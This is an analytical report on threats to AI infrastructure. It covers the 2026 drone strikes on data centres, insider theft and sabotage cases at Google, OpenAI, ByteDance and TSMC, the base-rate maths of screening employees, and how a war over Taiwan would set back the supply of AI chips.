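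Iran's case against Amazon has similar gaps. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the sites hit in March had any military use, or whether the attacks hindered any army. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps its classified and sensitive government work inside the United States, though he thought the Gulf sites might have held some contractors' data. If he is right, Iran had a weak legal argument for attacking Amazon's Gulf sites, but an enemy would have a stronger one for attacking some of the company's US sites.

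### Stargate UAE and the cost of insurance

The Gulf states had hoped to become the world's third centre of AI after the United States and China. Iran has threatened their largest project, Stargate UAE, by name. It was planned as a ten-square-mile campus, but Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were revising the plan and considering splitting the project between several locations and building partly underground or with blast-resistant structures. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

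In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, the head of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site in the Gulf if a $5,000 drone could destroy it. Constellation sells electricity to American data centres, so it benefits if customers decide against building in the Gulf. His price for the drone is low, since most estimates for the Iranian Shahed start at around $20,000, but the comparison would still hold at $50,000.

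Insurers seem to share his worry. Joe Macejak, who handles digital infrastructure at the insurance broker Marsh, said they were reluctant to take on some of the risk. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover, which has become more expensive in the Gulf.

War exclusions are even more troublesome when the attacker can deny responsibility. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the American government attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine and did about $1.4 billion of damage to the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeal court rejected that argument in 2023, and the parties settled in early 2024, more than six years after the attack. The owner of a sabotaged data centre could face a similar dispute while trying to pay for a replacement.

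### Distance and covert attack in the United States

The largest American AI sites are thousands of kilometres from Russia, China and Iran, too far for the drones that reached Sasovo and the Gulf to hit them from those countries. Russia and China have missiles that could, but firing one at the American mainland would risk nuclear war. Distance is therefore good protection against the kind of attack that did most of the damage in 2026.

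Distance gives much less protection against a covert attack, because a saboteur can work from inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries it had sent deep into Russia and hit bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The operation took about 18 months to prepare. Russia may have tried something similar in Germany in August 2026, when a drone with explosives turned up near a cargo plane at Leipzig airport.

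The people whom Russia hires in Europe could do serious damage to a data centre without any such preparation if one of their fires spread. The damage could be on the scale of an accidental battery fire in September 2025 at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, which shut down more than 600 official computer systems, some for over a month. The fire also destroyed officials' files that had no copy elsewhere, a permanent loss of data similar to the one in Bahrain. A skilled saboteur might be able to set a fire that investigators could mistake for an accident like this one, as officials at first did at Black Tom.

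In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia and believed that this would take down most of the internet. He was acting on his own political views, not for a foreign state. An acquaintance reported his online messages, and he tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent. He was sentenced to ten years in prison. No single building is that important to the internet, but a competent attacker could have caused Amazon's customers large losses.

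Northern Virginia worries officials because it has so many data centres close together. *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025) quotes the local congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, who called the concentration a "huge problem" and thought the area was becoming more of a target than Washington. His comparison may be exaggerated, but the concentration does make an attack on the power grid more attractive. A saboteur would need to damage many separate buildings to stop the computing directly, but the buildings share a grid, and in 2024 a single faulty line made 60 of them switch to backup power.

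Hackers could also try to stop a site without entering it. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says people overlook the computers that control cooling, fire suppression and doors. Someone who took over those systems could shut the servers down. In most cases the servers would probably restart once engineers regained control, as Ukraine's grid did, so such an attack seems more likely to disrupt a site temporarily than to destroy its computing capacity.

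Even a short loss of computing might affect the American government in wartime. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity.

### The Gladstone report

The best-known warning about American AI sites predates the 2026 strikes. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. Gladstone had written a report on AI risks for the State Department the year before. The 2025 report considered whether the United States could safely run a secret government programme to build superhuman AI, and concluded that existing companies and data centres were far too insecure.

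The Harrises based this mainly on interviews with people from AI companies, data-centre operators, intelligence agencies and special forces. They also visited a large technology company's data centre with former special-forces soldiers, who looked for weaknesses. They made three main claims about sites:

- China could steal model weights and other secrets from any of the leading AI data centres.
- A cheap attack on the right component could close a site worth billions of dollars for months. Many replacement parts come from China, which could delay them.
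- Owners need to design security in from the start, because some weaknesses would be impractical to fix in a finished building.

They also described two incidents at unnamed companies. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre. In the other, someone attacked a component whose failure would have closed the site for months.

These claims are hard to check because the report does not name the companies and the published version leaves out technical details. Withholding them was reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but outsiders have to take the conclusions on trust, as they do with FERC's secret study of the grid. Soldiers trained to break into places are also likely to find a way in. They can show that an attack is possible, but their findings are weaker evidence of whether China would attempt one. OpenAI, which the report criticised for leaving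 a security flaw open for months, told *Time* magazine that the claims appeared outdated.

The claim about slow repairs is the best supported. The long waits for large transformers are public knowledge, and AWS was still repairing its sites in the Emirates more than six months after fairly cheap drones hit them. But those drones carried military explosives, so the strikes do not show that a small covert team could do as much damage. Interviews and a visit are not enough to establish that every leading site is vulnerable to Chinese theft. Dependence on Chinese suppliers is not evidence of sabotage either, though it would be a supply problem in a war even if nobody had tampered with the parts.

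### Defences and their limits

Data centres already have fences, cameras and guards designed to keep people out, which would have stopped Pendley more easily than they could stop a drone. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, suggests building screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and hanging nets or covers to make it harder to observe from the air. These are among the cheaper measures, and they would also give some protection against gunfire like that which damaged Metcalf.

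Owners can also install radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. Stopping them is harder because aviation law generally forbids a private company to jam a drone's signals or shoot it down without official permission, and some drones no longer use a radio link that can be jammed. A warning might still give staff time to take shelter.

Olshansky, whose own data centre burned, doubts that physical protection is realistic in a war zone. He said no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. A site deep underground might survive one, but he considers building there impractical. It would be especially difficult for AI data centres, because a large campus produces as much heat as a city's worth of heaters, so much of its cooling equipment would have to stay on the surface.

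Splitting an AI campus between several locations would reduce the loss from any one attack. Microsoft already connects some of its AI sites so that they can train a model together. But chips in different places exchange data more slowly, and the connecting cables become a new target. Each location also needs its own grid connection, which American developers are already struggling to get.

Spare parts would probably be better value against sabotage in the United States. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, compared with billions for the site it supplies. An owner that kept a spare could get the site running again in weeks instead of years, provided the spare fitted and the attacker had not damaged the chips. Several companies could share a stock of spares, as electricity utilities do. An employee with access to the building could get past nearly all of these defences.

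## Insiders at AI and chip companies

Since 2022, insiders at AI and chip companies have been accused of copying files, recording meetings and disrupting a model's training. Only disrupting training is sabotage, and there is no sign that any state was involved in the best-known case. Where secrets were taken, prosecutors have found espionage much harder to prove than theft.

### Linwei Ding at Google

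Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal account. According to Business Today, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first alleged that he took more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and the evidence ran to over 2,000 pages.

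A few months after the copying began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. The 2024 indictment says Google did not question him about copying files until December 2023, months after he had copied most of them.

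In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors had to prove for the theft counts that he took the secrets to benefit someone other than Google. For economic espionage, they also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding had this intention or knowledge between May 2022 and April 2023. The timing probably hurt the prosecution, because Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after he had copied the files. The ruling leaves open whether he later hoped to help the Chinese state.

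Chhabria later sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison for the thefts and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing, although his August ruling had used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Eslinger (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* that Chhabria had also rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

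Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so these add little to the evidence that he acted for China.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting conversations, which does not require a link to any state. Alfozan's job gave him access to the building, and he allegedly used the recorder to listen to meetings he had no authority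 to attend. According to the complaint, cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates.

OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Safak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*. In that statement, OpenAI did not address what executives had said in the room.

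Prosecutors added in later court filings that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days after his arrest. His wife and baby left the next day on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to the filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

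In November prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, adds that he had been in contact with the Saudi communications minister. The recordings allegedly covered dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. OpenAI had said the device it found was installed on 28 September, so if both accounts are right, there was probably another recorder or an earlier installation.

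Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. His contacts may have an innocent explanation, since he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and the minister spoke at a round table he hosted. The recordings are much harder to explain innocently if they are what prosecutors say, though he could have made them to advance his own career. No court has yet decided whether he made them for a state.

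### Nvidia and Alice Huang

In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who is not related to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips. The newspaper said American authorities had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Korea Times' *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

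Nvidia's board opened an investigation in November but said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had suffered. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return. On 1 December he testified under oath to leaders of two House committees. He said he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy, and in his opening statement he denied ever giving her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026).

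Reuters found that American officials agreed on the underlying intelligence but disagreed about what it meant. In an account carried by Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, its sources gave these positions:

- The FBI thought the intelligence did not show that Alice Huang was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence.
- The CIA thought it did not clearly show that she had sensitive national-security information or was passing it to China, but that new evidence might emerge.
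- Some officials took her contact with China's Ministry of State Security as a sign that she was cooperating. A classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her.

China denies the espionage allegations. In mid-November IBTimes UK's *Was Alice Huang Really a Chinese Spy?* noted that the authorities had announced no espionage charges against either of them. The reinstatement is weak evidence in Jensen Huang's favour, because the president who publicly wanted him back also led the government that advised the board.

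The authorities are separately investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled restricted chips to China. Smuggling would add to China's compute without anyone stealing a secret. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that as far as he knew it had not diverted chips. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government statement quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

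Checks on the nationality of Nvidia's employees would not have covered Alice Huang, who worked for a customer. A more relevant rule, which already applied to Jensen Huang, requires people with American security clearances, whatever their origins, to disclose certain relationships with foreign nationals. He told the committees he had not known about this requirement, according to a lawmaker quoted in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets*.

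### Sabotage at ByteDance and a leak at TSMC

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later accused him of maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Rumours in China put the damage at more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated and said its commercial services had kept working. It sued the intern, a graduate student, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Chinese media reported that he was unhappy about how his team shared out computing resources, and that he denied responsibility. A few weeks after news of the lawsuit, research he had led won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

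If the accusation is true, a talented employee with a workplace grievance sabotaged an AI project, and no foreign service had to recruit him. The damage was probably temporary if ByteDance had saved copies of the model. But a few deliberate failures can be hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults.

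In the TSMC case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers in August 2025 over the alleged theft of secrets of the company's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to chipmakers. Prosecutors said he obtained the secrets from two former colleagues to help his new employer win more of TSMC's orders. TSMC had noticed unusual access during routine monitoring and reported it.

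The case shows that a secret can matter to national security even if the person who takes it has an ordinary commercial motive. Prosecutors used Taiwan's National Security Act, although the engineers were Taiwanese and the alleged beneficiary was a supplier from a friendly country. The supplier, Tokyo Electron, dismissed an employee and said it had found no evidence that the information had gone to anyone else.

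### How many AI researchers come from abroad

American AI depends heavily on people born elsewhere. The most widely cited count, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The count is based on where people studied, so it misses Chinese-born people who went to an American college. It also doesn't record citizenship, and many of these researchers may have naturalised.

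The count is four years old and includes universities. AI companies do not usually publish their staff's nationalities, so evidence about them is more anecdotal. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the *New York Times*.

The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still doing so in 2025. If a rule pushed such researchers out, the United States could therefore lose people who had shown no intention of leaving.

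### Limits based on nationality

The best argument for limiting foreign nationals' access is that their governments may be able to force them to help. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The authorities can also pressure an employee's parents or siblings in China, so even someone loyal to an American employer may find it hard to refuse. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reports that two men arrested over spying on the US Navy said they had not been free to refuse the Ministry of State Security. People under arrest have a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible.

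American employers also find it hard to check the background of someone who grew up in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a foreign national who steals secrets may have a safe place to go and a job waiting there.

Existing American rules are narrower than a ban. Showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. But permanent residents are exempt. Ding was already a permanent resident when he began copying files, and Alfozan had been one for almost five years when he joined OpenAI. The measures Nvidia announced in late 2026 would not change this, because they deal mainly with customers and sales rather than with whom Nvidia hires. Its board set up a committee on national security and exports, and the company promised to hire a compliance chief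 and make customers use software that tracks its chips.

A ban on noncitizens, including permanent residents, would have kept both Ding and Alfozan away from their employers' secrets, but it would also have excluded a large share of the people who build American AI. It would not have covered the citizens involved in other cases, or most of the known spies at Los Alamos, who were also citizens.

The legal pressure on Chinese citizens is real, but it applies to all of them, so an employer cannot use it to identify the few who have given in. Some officials told CNN they found it hard to believe that a businesswoman in Alice Huang's position was not working for Beijing, partly because of this legal pressure. A former senior counterintelligence official replied that "a lot of these people are guilty of just being Chinese", according to NDTV Profit's *Is The Spy Narrative Falling Apart?*.

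Blanket suspicion could also make coercion more effective. An employee whose family has been threatened can go to the company's security team, as William Sebold went to an American consulate in 1939, but he is less likely to do so if he expects to lose his job. There is no public evidence that anyone coerced Ding. His undisclosed job offer and his own start-up were better warning signs than his citizenship, and a company can require every employee to disclose outside work.

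Restricting a few very sensitive posts to citizens would be easier to defend than a general ban, especially if the company considered each person's circumstances and let anyone excluded move to another job at the same pay. The company would still need to protect itself from the citizens who filled those posts.

### Why most alarms would be false

Employers could instead screen everyone, using interviews, financial records and monitoring of computer use. But foreign agents are probably very rare, so even a fairly accurate screen would flag mostly innocent people.

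Suppose a company has 10,000 staff and 10 of them are agents. A screen catches 80% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many agents work at AI companies.

| | Agents | Other staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | About 500 | About 508 |
| Cleared | 2 | About 9,490 | About 9,492 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 508 people flagged are agents, or about 1.6%. If the company dismissed everyone on the list, it would lose about 62 innocent employees for each agent it removed, and two agents would remain. Half of those flagged would be agents only if the screen wrongly flagged about one innocent person in 1,250.

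The US National Research Council did a similar calculation in 2003 when it reviewed lie-detector tests. It also imagined 10,000 employees with 10 spies among them. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also have flagged about 1,600 innocent people. The council concluded that lie detectors were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

Screening by nationality would do worse than the imaginary screen. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 staff are foreign nationals and 8 of the 10 agents are among them, an assumption that favors this approach. A foreign national at this company would be more than nine times as likely as a citizen to be an agent. But only one foreign national in 375 would be an agent, so banning foreign nationals would remove 2,992 innocent people to catch the same eight agents.

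A second check would help. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, about six agents and 25 innocent people would fail both, so about a fifth of the people who failed both would be agents. In practice the mistakes would often be related. For example, if both checks counted relatives in China as a warning sign, the second would mostly repeat the first's errors.

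How the company responds to a flag therefore matters a great deal. It could reasonably have a small team review 508 people's access records in confidence, because most of them would lose nothing. Suspending the same people would disrupt hundreds of careers and probably the company's work. Past failures also suggest being cautious about people who pass the screening. Edward Snowden, an American-born contractor, had a security clearance when he copied a huge number of secret files from the NSA in 2013.

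### Controls that apply to everyone

After Snowden's leak, the NSA said it would require two people whenever system administrators handled certain sensitive data. This kind of control does not depend on identifying disloyal staff. In the imaginary company, an agent who needed approval from a randomly chosen colleague would have about a one in 1,100 chance of getting another agent. The real protection would be weaker because agents may choose whom to ask, and busy colleagues may approve requests without reading them.

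Companies can also limit how many people have access to a secret. If only 200 of the 10,000 employees could copy model weights, and the agents were spread evenly across the staff, there would most likely be no agent among the 200. But agents would try to get those jobs, so the company would still want to check the 200 more carefully. Checking 200 people in depth is much more practical than investigating the whole staff, and the checks are fairer if they apply equally to citizens and foreign nationals.

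A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights recommended keeping them on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. In 2025 Anthropic described similar protections, including requiring two people to approve access to its weights and limiting how much data could leave its systems, but said these safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Limits on outgoing data work particularly well for weights because a leading model's files are huge. They would do much less to protect a design document or a useful idea, which may fit on one page.

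No single control would have dealt with every case here. Google discovered its loss only later, but an alert about bulk copying, or a rule that someone else had to approve it, might have stopped Ding in 2022. Neither would have stopped someone from recording with a microphone, but OpenAI reportedly found the recorder during a routine check of the room. TSMC detected the alleged leak there through routine monitoring. Routine checks and monitoring both work without anyone first suspecting a particular employee.

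The main drawback of controls on insiders is that they slow work. AI researchers often borrow one another's code and change experiments at short notice, and a rival that lets them do so freely may move faster. A company can limit the delays by saving its strictest controls for actions that are both dangerous and fairly rare, such as copying weights, entering a server hall alone or altering another team's training run. An intern, for example, rarely needs to change experiments other than his own.

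## A war over Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

Controls on employees can protect an AI company's secrets and machines, but not its supply of new chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. A war there would cut the supply of new chips to nearly all AI companies, while the 2026 attacks on data centres reduced the existing computing capacity of a few.

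### Taiwan's share of the supply

TSMC's share of about 90% covers only the most advanced chips. Taiwan's share is smaller in estimates that include older processes. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* cites the research firm TrendForce, which estimated that Taiwan had 71% of advanced capacity in 2021 and expects it to have 58% by 2030.

TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Its advanced packaging is even more concentrated in Taiwan. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS packaging to 125,000 wafers a month, well above its output at the end of 2025. Much of the expansion is in Taibao, a southern town of about 40,000 people, according to Morningstar's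 *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

### What Arizona could make alone

The consultant Handel Jones estimates that TSMC's first Arizona fab processes about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000–300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan, and that Arizona provides 10–12% of TSMC's global supply. His estimates appeared in a December 2026 *New York Times* report that 聯合新聞網 summarised.

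The four big AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so the Arizona fab could have met much of that year's AI demand if it had dropped Apple and its other non-AI customers. Demand has grown since, and Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, needs a 3-nanometre process that Arizona does not yet run. But Nvidia could keep ordering the previous generation, Blackwell, which Arizona already makes.

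Every Blackwell die made in Arizona still goes to Taiwan to be packaged with its memory (James 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*). If Taiwan were cut off today, Arizona would produce plenty of logic dies but almost no finished AI accelerators.

Several projects should reduce this dependence:

- TSMC expects high-volume production at its second Arizona fab from the third quarter of 2027. It plans to start moving equipment into a third that September, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.
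- In June 2026 TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor agreed to expand advanced packaging in Arizona over ten years, as Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, reports.
- GlobalFoundries will make interposers, the layer of silicon wiring in a CoWoS package, in New York State from the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*.
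- TSMC aims to start its own advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029, t.media reports.

Intel offers a rival packaging method and is preparing to expand it for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A chip designed for CoWoS would probably have to be redesigned to use Intel's method.

A war in 2027 would therefore do much more damage to AI than the same war in 2030. Even in 2030, Arizona's fabs would be at least one generation behind Taiwan's, because Taiwanese law requires this of overseas fabs. The *New York Times* describes the rule as partly a way to keep Taiwan worth defending.

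### Korean memory and Dutch machines

Two South Korean companies supply roughly four-fifths of all high-bandwidth memory, and their American rival, Micron, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. South Korean plants might keep working through a war confined to Taiwan. But South Korea imports nearly all its fuel by sea and hosts about 28,500 American troops, so it might not be able to stay out of the war.

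ASML is in the Netherlands, far from the likely fighting, and would matter most afterwards. TSMC is usually estimated to have about half of all the EUV machines in use, which would be well over 100. Replacing them all would take about two years of ASML's entire output.

China might be able to slow the replacement without attacking anything, because it dominates the refining of rare-earth metals. According to Observer, TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case China restricts exports.

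### A blockade

A blockade could stop the chip plants without damaging them. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, and natural gas generates nearly half its electricity.

In 2025 the think tank CSIS published the results of 26 war games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In most of them the designers fixed in advance how much force each side would use, from boarding merchant ships to open war, and in the rest the players decided. Fuel was Taiwan's weakest point. If no ships got through, its natural gas ran out in about ten days and its coal in about seven weeks. Escorted convoys could bring in more, though often with heavy losses. The games were about Taiwan's survival rather than its chip exports, and the results depend on the designers' rules, such as how many ships would risk the voyage.

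TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could keep its plants running for a while by cutting off other users, though this would be hard to justify while homes had no power. The plants would also run short of imported chemicals and spare parts.

Finished chips might be easier to get out, because they are small and valuable enough to travel by air. A blockade of shipping alone might therefore let many through, and China might even prefer that, since its electronics factories use Taiwanese chips too. If China also closed the airspace, exports would nearly stop, and so would the flights that carry dies made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging.

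### An invasion

An invasion would endanger the plants and the power stations, ports and engineers they depend on. China would probably gain little by capturing the plants intact. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, parts, software and diagnosis. His claim is plausible, although he had an interest in discouraging an attack.

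In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or roughly 10% of world output, in its first year. It assumed that the United States would be drawn in, Taiwan's chip exports would stop, trade between China and the West would shrink sharply and financial markets would fall. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output.

These estimates probably understate the current cost, because they predate most of the AI investment boom. The five largest technology investors spent the equivalent of 2.3% of American GDP on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Many of their new buildings would stand empty without new chips.

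### Destroying the plants on purpose

In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in "Broken Nest", an article in the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded. They doubted that the threat of American intervention would keep deterring China as its army grew stronger. They argued that losing TSMC would cripple China's high-tech industry in the middle of a war. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion was confirmed.

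Some Americans have discussed the idea. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. That year Congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the possibility of telling China that the United States would blow up TSMC, though he said he was not recommending it.

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied to Moulton that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. The intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, had argued in 2022 that destruction was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. If he is right, the explosives would add little to the deterrent, and if Taiwan survived the war, it would have needlessly destroyed its most important industry.

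The case for the threat has also weakened since 2021. American export controls have cut many Chinese companies off from TSMC's best processes, and less than a tenth of the company's revenue now comes from customers in China, compared with about three-quarters from North America. Destroying the plants would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. China's leaders also want Taiwan for nationalist reasons and for its military position, neither of which depends on chips.

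Disabling the machines would be less drastic than blowing up the plants. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to do this if China invaded, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut its machines down remotely. It is unclear whether a remote shutdown would work if the island's communications had failed, or how easily engineers could reverse one. If they could, Taiwan would be able to deny China the plants and still use them after the war.

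China also has a motive to stop the plants, since the United States now depends on them more than China does. It could try to do so covertly, by hacking the plants or Taiwan's power grid, or by using an insider. In August 2018 a virus on a newly installed machine spread through several TSMC plants, apparently by accident, and halted production, which took about three days to recover. A deliberate attack could be worse, but TSMC would probably lose weeks of output rather than years from hacking alone. Physical destruction would be harder to deny, and China would lose any hope of using the plants itself.

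### What earthquakes show about recovery

Earthquakes provide the best evidence of how quickly chip plants restart. On 3 April 2024, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.2 hit Taiwan, its strongest in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70% of its chipmaking equipment running again within ten hours, and its EUV machines were undamaged. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 was closer to TSMC's southern plants and ruined many partly finished wafers, but the loss was only about $160 million.

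The earthquake of September 1999, which killed more than 2,400 people, interrupted production for longer. It badly damaged a switching station and transmission lines, cutting power to northern Taiwan. Most of the chip plants in Hsinchu, then the centre of the industry, had only minor damage, but the plants stood idle for days and took weeks to return to normal output. After a blockade, the plants might restart at a similar pace if staff had been able to maintain the equipment.

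Damaged plants take much longer to recover. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan wrecked equipment at Renesas's chip plant in Naka. Production resumed after about three months and supply took about six to recover, even though customers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help. In 2021 a fire at the same site damaged 23 machines in a small part of the building, and output took about three months to return to normal.

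These were single plants in a country at peace, with suppliers and customers eager to help. If a war damaged many plants at once, their owners would compete for the same machines and engineers. Repairs could plausibly take a year or two, and rebuilding destroyed plants could take four years or more.

### The setback in months

We can use these recovery times to estimate how far a war would set back AI computing. Suppose the compute stock grows at a rate g per month, and a war then cuts the supply of new chips to a fraction f of its pre-war level for T months.

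Before the war, the monthly supply equals g times the stock. During the war the world therefore adds fgT times its original stock, and ends with 1 + fgT times what it had. On the old trend it would have reached that point in only ln(1 + fgT)/g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. The setback is the difference between this time and the time that actually passed:

**Delay = T − ln(1 + fgT)/g**

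Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That makes g about 0.080, a doubling time of just under nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives almost the same rate for the flow, a doubling every nine months.

If war cut supply to a tenth for two years, growth in AI compute would be delayed by about 22 months. The stock of compute would grow by 19% in that time, instead of nearly sevenfold on the old trend, leaving the world with less than a fifth of the compute expected.

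A tenth is a rough guess for a war in 2027. Chinese factories might keep operating, and Samsung and Intel could make and package some chips outside Taiwan, but few companies have designed their leading AI chips for those two companies to make. The other cases below use equally rough assumptions.

| Case | Supply left (f) | Duration in months (T) | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial blockade | 0.5 | 6 | 3.3 |
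| Near-total blockade, plants intact | 0.1 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Long war, plants repairable | 0.1 | 24 | 21.8 |
| Plants destroyed, some production replaced elsewhere | 0.25 | 48 | 39.6 |
| Supply stays at its pre-war level but stops growing | 1 | 24 | 10.6 |

AI computing depends heavily on chip factories continuing to expand. In the last case, even if the war destroyed nothing, a two-year halt in expansion would put AI computing more than ten months behind.

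Attacks on data centres would matter less. Destroying 20% of the world's stock of AI chips while supply continued would cause a delay of −ln(0.8)/g, or 2.8 months, at first. The delay would fall to about one month after a year, because the lost chips would make up a smaller share of the total as new ones arrived. A 20% loss is about twice what the world's five largest AI sites hold together, and far more than the attacks of 2026 destroyed.

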